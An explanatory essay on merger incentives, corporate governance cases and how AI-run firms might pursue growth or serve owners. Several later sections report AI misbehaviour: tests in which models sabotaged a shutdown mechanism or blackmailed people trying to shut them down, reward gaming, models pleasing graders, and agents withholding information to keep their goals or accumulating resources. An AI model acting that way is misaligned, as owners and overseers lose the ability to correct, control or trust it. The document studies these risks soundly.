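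In a merger of equals, two companies of similar size divide the shares and board seats of the combined company about evenly, and their chief executives must settle who will run it. *Do CEOs of Target Firms Trade Power for Premium?* (Wulf, 2000), a draft of a paper published in 2004, compared 40 such mergers from the 1990s with similar mergers in which the acquirer took charge. The two groups created about the same combined value. But the target's shareholders gained only 3.89% at the announcement of a merger of equals, against 9.44% in the other deals, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *CEOs Serve Themselves First in Mergers of Equals*. They gained even less when the agreement included a plan for who would succeed as chief executive or chairman. The target's chief executive had less to lose from a low price in the mergers of equals, owning 0.4% of the company on average, compared with 2.8%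 in the other deals.

Forty deals is a small sample, and Wulf offered other possible explanations. Mergers of equals take longer to close, attract fewer rival bids and often happen in industries where investors already expect mergers.

Other researchers have found no such trade. *Are Acquisition Premiums Lower Because of Target CEOs' Conflicts of Interest?* reports that premiums were no lower when the acquirer kept the target's chief executive, and that acquirers tended to keep chief executives with skills their own executives lacked. Fich later co-authored a study of merger bonuses that weighs against his earlier conclusion. That study found that acquirers paid less when the target's chief executive received a bonus, but Drexel University's *Merger Bonuses Important to Protecting Shareholder Wealth of Acquired Companies* says the evidence did not fit a transfer of wealth to the acquirer's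 shareholders.

Companies had to report bonuses and golden parachutes in their filings, so much of this money was public by the time shareholders voted. But shareholders can't learn from a filing what price their chief executive would have obtained without the reward. An AI manager would have no use for share options or a consulting contract, though the human directors who approved its deals might.

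### Trading before the announcement

Confidential talks also give anyone who hears about them a chance to profit, and the most profitable way is often to buy call options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is above the current share price and the date is near, the option is cheap and usually expires worthless, but a takeover bid can multiply its value overnight.

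Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *Informed options trading prior to takeover announcements*, examined 1,859 American takeovers from 1996 to 2012. In about a quarter of them, trading in the target's options was abnormally heavy during the 30 days before the announcement. In a 2017 draft, the researchers counted 467 such deals and looked for innocent explanations. News or rumours had preceded only 40 of them, and none of the option trades came from directors, officers or large shareholders who had to report their dealings. Removing every deal with a plausible public explanation left 236, or 13% of the sample.

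Some of the 236 suspicious takeovers are probably false alarms. A test at the 5% level would flag about 93 of 1,859 deals by chance, and those deals would have no public explanation either. But the pattern closely resembles the trades that the Securities and Exchange Commission has prosecuted as illegal insider trading. The commission brought cases over about 8% of all the takeovers and 10% of the suspicious ones (24 of 236), so takeovers with unusual options trading were only slightly more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

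This trading shows that merger secrets leak and that some people profit from them. It doesn't show that the profits cause mergers, since the traders may have had no say in the deal. An AI manager wouldn't buy options for itself, but employees, advisers or contractors who could read its files would have the same opportunity to profit that bankers have now.

### Oracle and NetSuite

The software company Oracle bought a smaller rival, NetSuite, for $9.3 billion in 2016. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, owned 28.4% of Oracle and 39.8% of NetSuite, and his family and related entities held additional NetSuite shares.

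Oracle shareholders sued, alleging that the company had overpaid for NetSuite by $3 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Larry Ellison Defeats Conflict Claim on Oracle-NetSuite Deal* (2023). Such an overpayment would have brought Ellison about $1.19 billion as a NetSuite shareholder and cost him $850 million as an Oracle shareholder, for a net gain of roughly $340 million. Oracle's other shareholders would have lost more than $2 billion, before counting gains on any NetSuite shares they also held.

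In the *Oracle amended complaint* (2019), the shareholders alleged that the deal had been planned in private before formal negotiations began, and that Ellison had promised NetSuite's co-founder that the business would stay intact inside Oracle. They said the bargaining that followed was for show, with Oracle offering $100 a share, NetSuite asking for $125, and the two companies settling on $109. They also objected that the bank advising Oracle's negotiating committee stood to earn $17 million if the purchase went ahead.

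After a ten-day trial, the judge, Glasscock (2023), rejected the claims in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*. He found that Ellison had left the room before Oracle's board first discussed buying NetSuite, and that an independent committee had then run the negotiations. Glasscock wrote that Ellison might have been able to sway the directors but had not tried. The evidence about early contacts between the two companies conflicted. Oracle's board had told its co-chief executive, Safra Catz, not to discuss price when she met NetSuite's chief executive over dinner. NetSuite's chief executive testified that he had told her the company would expect a price like the one paid for Concur, another software company. Glasscock concluded that the conversation had gone no further.

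Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in January 2025, nearly eight years after the first complaint. It agreed that Ellison had not controlled Oracle and that the shareholders had failed to prove he withheld important information, as Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's NetSuite Purchase Win Secured by Top Delaware Court* (2025) reports. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether $109 was a fair price. A large conflict of interest is easy to see in share registers, but to prove that someone acted on it, the shareholders had to reconstruct private conversations years later.

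### Delaware's 2025 law

Two months after the Oracle ruling, Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made it easier to defend conflicted deals. The strict rule for taking a company private calls for approval by both an independent committee and the other shareholders. Courts had extended that rule to a controlling owner's other deals with the company. Under the new law, either approval is generally enough for those other deals. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to obtain at least one of them. Had the law applied to Oracle, a properly informed and independent committee could have protected the deal even if Ellison had been in control.

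The law grew out of a dispute over Elon Musk's pay. After a Delaware court rejected it, Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas, and lawmakers feared that other companies would follow. Company registrations are linked to Delaware's second-largest source of revenue (Delaware Public Media, 2026). Supporters argued that companies needed clearer rules and that the state had to protect its position as the country's leading corporate home. Critics argued that the law broke with established principles and took away part of the courts' power to judge whether insiders had treated other shareholders fairly.

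A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged the law in court as unconstitutional. In February 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, including its application to earlier deals. The court decided whether legislators had the power to pass the law, not whether it makes shareholders better off.

Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) also notes that the law limits shareholders' access to company records. These limits could matter more for hidden benefits than the change in approvals, because a committee can protect shareholders only from conflicts it knows about, and internal records are one of the few ways for an outsider to discover the others. If founders hold special voting shares, other owners may also be unable to remove the directors on the committee.

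### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders of the start-up Inflection AI and 70 of its staff. It paid Inflection $620 million for a licence to its AI models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay its investors. In June 2024, Adept AI's founders and about two-thirds of its staff moved to Amazon in a similar deal. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired Groq's chief executive.

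Lawyers call these arrangements reverse acquihires. In an ordinary acquihire, one company buys another mainly for its staff. In the reverse form, the large company hires the core team and takes a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, so the start-up survives and may license the same technology to others. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) explains that there is generally no formal merger or acquisition.

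American companies have to notify the authorities when they acquire shares or assets above a certain value. Hiring people doesn't count as acquiring either, and companies can argue that a non-exclusive licence isn't an acquisition of assets. If they are right, they need not file documents or wait for permission, even when the payment is several times the threshold. The authorities can still learn of the deal from the news, but they don't get the internal documents or the chance to act before the team has moved. Losing that chance matters most, because a court can hardly order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

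Companies may have motives for these deals besides avoiding review. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and hiring them directly is faster than buying a company along with its debts and unwanted products. But in January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine whether companies were using the deals to get around merger review. In March a senior staff member argued that the deals clearly counted as acquisitions of assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later the agency's top antitrust official said they appeared to be designed solely to avoid reporting.

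The agency has been slower to change its rules. It can already investigate a deal that nobody reported, and companies are not allowed to structure a transaction to avoid notification. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* reports that Ferguson ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said the agency might issue guidance. MLex (2026) reported that in June 2026 the FTC was still asking the public whether its reporting requirements captured such deals.

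In these deals, as in the drug acquisitions that clustered just below the filing threshold, the companies may have chosen a form that avoided scrutiny by the authorities. An AI manager would have the same reason to choose it. If a start-up's most valuable workers were AI agents, the licence might even be enough by itself, because the buyer could copy the agents without hiring anyone.

### Secrets that owners want kept

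Confidential talks can protect the shareholders who are not told about them. Suppose a target's owners would accept 105 for their company and a buyer would pay up to 130. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, but how they divide the 25 depends on what each side knows about the other's limit. If the buyer learns that 105 is enough, it has little reason to offer more. If the target learns that the buyer can afford 130, it can hold out for nearly all of the 25. A negotiator who honestly revealed its own side's limit would therefore cost its shareholders money.

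Leaks do other damage too. News of a bid can push up the target's share price until the offer no longer looks generous, and the buyer may withdraw. Employees who fear for their jobs start answering recruiters' calls. Executives also have good reason to worry, since about two-thirds of the targets' chief executives in Hartzell and colleagues' sample had left within a year of the merger. Rivals can use the warning to approach customers or prepare a competing product. Ellison opposed buying NetSuite in 2015 partly because it could cause "confusion in the marketplace" while Oracle was still establishing its own online accounting software, and a leak might have caused the same confusion even without a deal.

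A listed company also cannot tell its shareholders a secret without telling everyone, because anyone can buy a share. So the board keeps the secret on the shareholders' behalf, and they have to trust the board until the deal is announced. A company with a single owner can avoid this problem by letting the owner follow the talks.

An AI manager that served its owners faithfully would therefore hide its price limit, its other bidders and its timetable from the other side. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether AI agents also make secret arrangements with each other against their owners' wishes. After the deal is signed, AI managers could improve on human ones by leaving a better record. A stored copy of every message and calculation would be better than two executives' memories of a dinner, provided that shareholders had the right to read it before they voted.

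## Theory: whose goals an AI-run firm would pursue

Unlike a human executive, an AI manager has no salary, career or reputation to protect unless its training or instructions supply an equivalent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) contrast the two in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Human agents bring their own preferences to a job, so an employer has to give them a reason to put its interests first. An AI agent's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the agent and designer have the same goal.

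### One deal and three managers

Suppose a merger would destroy $100 million of value for the acquirer's owners. The chief executive, who owns 0.5% of the shares, would lose $500,000 but gain $5 million in later pay from running a larger company, and so accepts. An AI manager told to maximise owner value refuses, because it would get no raise to offset the loss. An AI manager scored on revenue growth accepts, because the target's sales add to its score and the owners' loss does not reduce it.

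A manager who owns a fraction *a* of the company and expects a private benefit *b* from a deal gains whenever *b* > *aL*, where *L* is the total loss to the owners. In this example, *b* is 5 and *aL* is 0.005 × 100, or 0.5, so the executive gains. The executive would lose from the deal only by owning more than 5% of the company.

The extreme version of that remedy is to sell the manager the whole company, so that *a* is 100%. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that this can work if the manager has enough money and does not mind the risk. Hardly anyone could buy a large corporation on those terms. An AI manager would not need to, because its owners could make the value of the whole company its objective. This is the strongest argument for AI managers, and it holds even if they value companies no better than people do. An AI with this objective would still accept the deal by mistake if it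 overestimated the target's worth by more than $100 million.

The refusal depends entirely on the objective, however, and an AI manager could come to behave like the ambitious executive in several ways.

### What owners ask for

An AI manager that obeys its owner perfectly will also carry out the owner's ambitions. At some of the largest technology companies, that owner is easy to identify.

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, 2026). At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders' shares carry ten votes each. In April 2026, Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin held 25.3%, so they have a majority only if they vote together (Alphabet, *2026 Proxy Statement*, 2026).

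Pay has little to do with these founders' motives, so a manager can evidently have large plans without a salary. Page and Brin each draw a salary of $1 a year. Meta's board has concluded that Zuckerberg needs no cash pay or share awards, because his shareholding already aligns his interests with those of other owners.

In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) lists "potential acquisitions" among their uses, so Meta could buy other companies without diluting the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the plan. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which have 56.1% of the votes, then approved it in writing, and Meta needed no other shareholder's approval. The plan is due to take effect on January 19, 2027, but union pension funds and other shareholders have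 sued in Delaware to stop it, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. They allege that he "has always been fixated with his control", as Dina reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (2026).

Shares like these can make a bad deal cheaper for the person who decides on it. An owner with 13% of a company bears $13 million of a $100 million loss, and would accept the deal only in return for something they valued more, perhaps influence or prestige. Meta plans to give every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they hold. An owner who sold all the new shares would keep the same votes but bear only about $6.5 million of the loss. An agreement with the company restricts when Zuckerberg may sell his.

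Other shareholders can do little about such arrangements. In June 2026 a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis, estimates the proposal would have won about 96% without the ten-vote shares, assuming holders cast all of those votes against it.

A human chief executive who thought a founder's plan was foolish could argue, delay or resign. An obedient AI manager would offer less resistance, and one secretly trained to serve a single person would be even more dangerous.

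Founder control does not necessarily lead to empire building, though. A founder with billions of dollars in the company loses far more from a bad merger than a hired executive does, and Alphabet's board argues that the company's share structure gives it strategic flexibility. In the many large companies with no controlling owner, an AI manager told to maximise owner value would remove the main personal interest in merger decisions. At Meta or Alphabet, it would remove the hired managers' interests but not the founders'.

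Owners who care only about money might still give their AI managers a different objective. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people often do better in a negotiation if their representative is less eager for a deal than they are, and that they can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a person's. In the earlier example, the target's owners would accept 105 and the buyer would pay up to 130. If the target's AI refuses anything below 120, the target's owners gain at the buyer's expense. If the buyer's AI also refuses to pay more than 115, the deal fails and the two sides lose the 25 they could have shared. Either owner could relax the instruction, but a refusal that everyone expects to be temporary gives little advantage in a negotiation. AI managers might therefore make fewer mergers than their owners would like, for reasons unrelated to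 ambition.

### What the objective leaves out

Even a well-meaning owner cannot write down everything they want. Economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance, but people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's rewards have gaps for much the same reasons, and that such gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded an AI system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the same targets to collect points and never finished the race.

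Earnings per share, a common measure of corporate performance, can fail in a similar way. Suppose a company with 100 million shares makes a profit of $200 million a year, including $24 million in interest on $600 million of cash. It spends the cash on a business that earns $50 million a year but is worth only $500 million. The company loses the interest and gains the new earnings, so its profit rises to $226 million and its earnings per share rise from $2.00 to $2.26. An AI manager scored on earnings per share would make this purchase despite overpaying by $100 million.

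Boards have long written objectives for human managers, and some are harder to inflate. Alphabet's performance share award for senior executives pays between zero and twice its target, depending on how the company's three-year shareholder return ranks against those of other S&P 100 companies. A bad merger would raise revenue but should lower that return. However, the award pays nothing extra for a rank above the 75th percentile, and executives of a company near the bottom have none of the award left to lose. A manager who cared only about the award might respond to two poor years by making a risky acquisition in the third.

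A human executive has other reasons to hold back, such as shares they already own and the fear of dismissal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays her to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, she will walk around it, even though the contract does not mention vases, because she expects to pay for any damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Executives' concern for their careers therefore leads them into some bad mergers and keeps them out of others, and an AI manager would have no such concern.

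Unlike that robot, the AI agents that companies now use have learned about human customs from enormous amounts of text, and would usually recognise that the owner wants the vase intact. It is less clear how much weight they would give that wish when their score depends on the boxes.

Owners can narrow the gap by basing the objective on the whole company's results instead of one task. They can also reward the measurable part of a job less strongly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed why paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than paying them for test scores. Strong rewards for scores draw effort away from teaching that is harder to measure. An owner might likewise avoid scoring an AI manager on a merger's forecast cost savings, which are easy to count, because the deal's success may depend more on whether the target company's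 best engineers stay.

### Inspecting and changing an objective

An AI manager's bad objective may be easier to correct than a chief executive's bad motive. An owner can't remove a chief executive's wish to run a bigger company, but can read an AI's instructions, find that they reward revenue growth, and replace them the same day. Unlike a board assessing a candidate for chief executive, the owner can also test the AI on a thousand invented mergers before trusting it with a real one, changing one detail at a time to see which deals it accepts.

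These advantages apply fully to written instructions, but only partly to what a model has learned in training. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI agent's goals come from several sources, so they are not a copy of its user's or its maker's. The sources are the model's training text, rewards for good conduct, rewards for completing tasks, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the agent's situation. The owner of a company might write only one of these. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn not to urinate indoors, or only to avoid the living room.

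Training can also have effects that nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then advised a user who was having trouble with their spouse to hire an assassin. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents are built to optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

Testing reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Two agents can behave alike in every test and still have different goals, and experiments have found that training can teach models to please whoever grades them. Boards aren't certain of their executives' goals either, and they rely on interviews and a single career history to judge them. An owner who tests an AI manager thoroughly may well know more about how it will handle a merger than a board knows about a new chief executive, at least for deals that resemble the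 tests.

The owner must also notice that something needs changing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to put a decision into effect. An owner may have the right to rewrite an AI manager's objective but not use it, because most of what the owner knows about the company comes from that manager.

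### Why almost any goal needs resources

An AI manager might try to expand a company even if nobody had rewarded it for growth. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged, because these help achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to fetch coffee, which has to stay in operation to do so.

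Arbel and colleagues apply the thesis to companies run by AI. Money, licences and computing power will be useful both to an agent that operates vending machines and to one that searches for new drugs. The amount of computing power such agents can use may also have no natural limit. A person can use only so much food, but an AI agent with more computing power can run more copies of itself and let each copy reason for longer.

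A merger is one way to acquire such resources. Suppose the company with $600 million in cash must either pay it out to the owners or spend it on the business worth $500 million. An AI manager whose goal is the owners' wealth will pay it out, since the cash is worth more to them than the business. An AI manager with a goal that the company itself must achieve, such as curing a disease or leading an industry, may buy the business instead, because it would then control assets worth $500 million rather than none of the money. It would then be acting like the oil executives in Jensen's account of free cash flow, although it would have no salary or status at stake.

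The thesis applies less to limited tasks. An AI agent told to keep one warehouse stocked within a fixed budget has little use for a second company. Owners can also limit what an agent can do. Arbel and colleagues describe digital permissions that would let one agent spend up to $100 and another only view information. And an agent that regularly overpaid for resources would end up with fewer of them.

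Arbel and colleagues also see an advantage in this dependence on resources, because an AI agent that needs money to achieve its goal has a reason to avoid fines and damages, even if it doesn't value obeying the law. These penalties would deter the agent only if it expected to be caught and to pay more than it gained.

If an AI manager also tried to keep its goals unchanged, it would undermine the owner's ability to correct a bad objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system that expected a human to rewrite its objective might withhold information to influence the change. Human executives resist change too, and companies often have to pay them to leave. Hadfield and Koh report that in tests in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. The tests were artificial,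 so they don't establish how often a model running a company would resist its owners, but they make it unsafe to assume that it never would.

One proposed remedy is to design an agent that remains unsure what its owner wants and treats corrections as useful information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the results in this area as mainly theoretical. The remedy also depends on the owner's judgment and motives, because an agent that learns its objective from human corrections will learn the wrong one if the person correcting it is mistaken or wants to build an empire.

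### Competition among AI-run firms

Competition might also favour companies that guard and accumulate resources, whatever their designers intended. Arbel and colleagues develop part of this argument in a proposal for a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own an A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would act through a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the company's act, whichever agent signed it.

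Suppose the agent that holds the key is told to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy of the same model is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first agent shares the key, the second can spend the company's money on the Copenhagen flight, and the first has no legal remedy. The first agent therefore has reason to share full control only with agents that have the same goal, and to give others narrow tasks, such as finding the cheapest car to the airport.

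Some agents will misjudge whom to trust. Agents with conflicting goals will then race to spend the same money until their company runs out. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the surviving companies will be those whose agents work consistently towards one set of goals. They welcome this, because the law can deter an organisation with stable goals more easily than a shifting group of agents. But they expect those goals generally to match those of the company's top AI managers, so even a company whose agents all work towards the same goals could fail to pursue what its human owners want.

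A coherent company would not necessarily be ambitious, since it could pursue a modest goal just as consistently. But companies that grow might have an advantage. Suppose two companies each earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other pays half its earnings to its owners. After 20 years, the first is 6.7 times its original size and the second 2.7 times. The owners of both may be equally well off once they count their dividends, but the first company controls about two and a half times as much capital. If size helps companies survive or outbid rivals, those that reinvest their profits will gradually make up more of the economy.

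Competition also punishes waste, so a company that keeps losing $100 million on acquisitions should fall behind one that avoids such deals. That is a good reason to doubt that selection would favour empire building as such. But this pressure has been weak among human-run companies. The heavy losses of 1998 to 2001 came more than a decade after economists had described the problem, and a large company can absorb many bad mergers before it runs out of money.

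Human owners would also do some of the selecting. They would choose which AI manager to appoint and could insist on dividends, so the process might resemble animal breeding more than natural selection. But owners would need to be able to tell a faithful manager from an unfaithful one. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that shows what can happen when such differences are hard to detect. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines multiply unusually fast, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all production goes into making more machines, and people have nothing left to consume.

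Real owners have more information than the people in this model. They can see profits and dividends, and would notice if both stopped. They would find it harder to judge an AI manager that reported healthy profits, spent them on acquisitions and promised larger dividends later. Shareholders already struggle to tell whether a human manager who does this is following a sound strategy or building an empire.

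## Theory: whether AI management means fewer and larger firms

An AI manager that served its owners faithfully would still have to decide which work to do inside the company and which to buy from others. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase compared the costs of these two options to explain why firms exist when people can trade in markets, and why one big firm does not produce everything. To use a market, a company has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. Inside the company, a manager can tell an employee what to do, but coordinating everyone becomes harder as the company grows. By Coase's rule, which the business school IMD (2026) restates, a company stops growing when one more transaction would cost as much to handle inside as outside.

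Without such a limit, companies would have good reason to keep growing. The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly is an incentive for "continuous and unlimited expansion".

### Limits on size that may be human

Hadfield and Koh point out that many of the limits on a firm's size seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words. Most would rather not work, so some shirk, and companies pay supervisors to watch them. The supervisors need supervisors too, which produces bureaucracy. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk.

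AI managers could greatly reduce the bureaucracy in large companies. Suppose one human manager can supervise ten people. A company with 100,000 workers then needs 11,111 managers in five layers. If a tenth of the useful information is lost at each layer, 59% reaches the chief executive. If AI managers could each supervise 1,000 agents, a company of the same size would need only 101 managers in two layers, and 81% of the information would reach the top.

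AI seems more likely to speed up communication than to end conflicts of interest. Agents can learn goals that nobody intended, and copies of one model may compete for the same money if they have different tasks, as Arbel and colleagues showed with the two flight bookings. A very large AI-run firm might still need some agents to monitor others.

### Scale and scope

A company might also produce more cheaply as it grows. Hadfield and Koh describe an automation feedback loop, in which AI agents generate data as they work and the company uses the data to improve them. The company can then cut its prices, win more customers and collect more data. Human workers learn from experience too, but more data eventually stops helping them, and each has to learn separately. A company can copy an improvement in one AI agent to all the others.

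Suppose unit costs fall by 10% each time a company's cumulative output doubles. A company that has produced eight times as much as its rival has gone through three more doublings, so its unit costs are about 27% lower. If learning stopped early, the rival would soon catch up.

This loop favours the largest company only if the data stays within that company. If every company in an industry rented its agents from one developer, and that developer could learn from all of their data, small companies would get the same improvements as large ones, and the developer would have the advantage of scale.

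Economies of scope, meaning savings from running different lines of business in one company, could lead a company to expand into new industries. AI agents may be able to apply what they learned in one field to another. They may also make it cheaper to coordinate unrelated businesses under one owner.

In *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) model how conglomerates form, prompted by the internet companies that had grown into conglomerates through acquisitions. Each firm in the model has scarce capabilities that make it more competitive in the markets where they are useful. Two firms can merge and pool their capabilities, one firm can split and divide its capabilities, and any firm can obtain capabilities that nobody owns yet. An industry structure is stable when none of these moves would be profitable.

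Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI. In the model, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating in many industries as the cost of holding unrelated capabilities in one firm falls and different markets begin to value similar capabilities.

A simpler example shows why the shift can be sudden. Suppose each pair of capabilities held in one firm earns an extra 10 a year but costs 11 to coordinate. Every pair loses 1, so each firm keeps to one capability. If the coordination cost drops to 9, every pair gains 1. A firm with ten capabilities has 45 pairs and gains 45. Two such firms gain 90 between them, but if they merge they have 190 pairs and gain 190. In this example, a small drop in coordination cost makes merging profitable, and the gain from merging grows with the size of the firms.

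Real capabilities vary in how useful they are to each other, so some mergers would become profitable long before others and the change would be more gradual. Hadfield and Koh also caution that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers. AI research might also create new products and industries, and theory does not settle whether established or new companies would supply them.

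### A company run by copies of one AI system

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel takes the removal of human limits much further in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company in which AI systems can do basically anything a person can, and fill every job. In his scenario, Google could buy computing power to run a million copies of its best engineers, with their judgment and experience, and could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

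Patel expects copying AIs to transform management even more than other work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, relies on filtered reports because he cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 middle managers, setting the strategy for every product and handling every negotiation. A central system, "mega-Sundar", would learn from what all the copies see and keep producing new ones. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for this one role. In his example, the system uses some of that computing power to simulate how the FTC would respond if Google bought eBay to challenge Amazon.

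Patel expects AI-run firms to be much larger than today's, but he does not think one of them must take over the economy. A company can plan very efficiently internally and still make things customers don't want. Profits and losses reveal the mistake, and a company that grows too large may drift away from market demand.

Patel also thinks the agency problem would disappear inside the firm but get worse between managers and shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. He was only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

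### When headquarters should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) gives a more precise account of when central control works better. It starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central planning. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, temporary or hard to express, so the people who have it should make the decisions.

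In one of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples, a café manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If nobody else can learn this, it is better for her to own the café and its ovens than for a chain to own them. She then has a stronger reason to learn, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with the chain. But if AI can work out local tastes from sales data, headquarters can have this knowledge too, and the benefits of running the cafés together matter more.

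Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. For two cafés, central ownership creates more value whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If the manager could earn 20% of the return alone, coordination is certain to justify central ownership once it raises the return by more than 60%. Now suppose there are *N* cafés, and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. The condition becomes

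λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α, a λ above about 2.4 is enough to make central ownership better if headquarters can keep track of 50 cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough. An AI system that doubles the capacity of headquarters therefore halves this threshold for the benefit from coordination. Central ownership may still be better when λ is lower, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

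The model favours large firms partly because it mainly covers knowledge moving towards the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could also move outwards from headquarters. If an independent café could get a chain's purchasing skills from an AI agent, it would have less reason to join the chain. They still expect the centre to have the advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other.

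They also mention other limits on central control. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make many of its own decisions, and on Earth a delay of milliseconds matters in share trading. The law may also require people to make decisions locally, or it may forbid a merger.

Companies have already used computers to centralise decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Mergers contributed to concentration in some service industries. Private equity firms often buy small companies to add to one they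 already own. These purchases rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence about AI managers, because they mostly concern older technology, and retailers and private equity firms had other reasons to expand, such as cheap credit. Better communication has also helped companies to shrink. IMD attributes the outsourcing boom of the 2000s to Indian technology companies, which made it cheap for companies to buy services they had previously produced themselves.

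### How the motives for merging would change

AI could weaken hiring as a motive for mergers. Microsoft made a deal with Inflection, and Amazon with Adept, because they wanted the start-ups' staff. A company that could run another AI as good as a first-rate engineer for the price of the computing power would have much less reason to pay for a start-up's team. It could also enter a new industry by copying its best AI managers instead of buying a company already in it. Companies could then grow larger with fewer mergers.

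Companies would still want things they couldn't copy. In one of Patel's examples, General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AI systems with the same skills, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. Patel expects such data and intellectual property to become more valuable as labour becomes easier to copy. General Motors might license the model and data, but if Tesla refused to help a competitor, General Motors could get them only by acquiring Tesla.

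Cheaper integration would strengthen the case for mergers. Merging companies have to combine their accounts, computer systems and suppliers. A merger that saved $500 million but cost $600 million to carry out would lose $100 million. If AI agents cut the cost of integration to $200 million, the same merger would create $300 million of value.

But AI could also shrink the savings from merging. Two companies that each spend $100 million a year on head-office work can save up to $100 million a year by merging and closing one head office. If AI agents did each company's head-office work for $5 million a year, the merger would save at most $5 million a year. The cost-saving motive for mergers would remain strongest where size reduces costs that AI cannot easily cut, such as the cost of building a factory.

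Cheaper contracts might make it unnecessary to own another company. Mahroum (2025) bases his argument in *Will AI Kill the Firm?* on the work of Coase and the economist Oliver Williamson. Williamson held that people making a deal cannot foresee everything and sometimes take advantage of each other, and that the danger is greatest when an investment is highly specialised.

For example, a supplier has to spend 60 on a machine that makes parts for only one customer. The parts are worth 100 to the customer, and the two agree on a price of 80. Once the supplier has bought the machine, the customer can insist on paying 30. The supplier will accept, because the machine is useless for anything else. A supplier that expects this will not buy the machine. If the two companies merge, neither has a reason to exploit the other.

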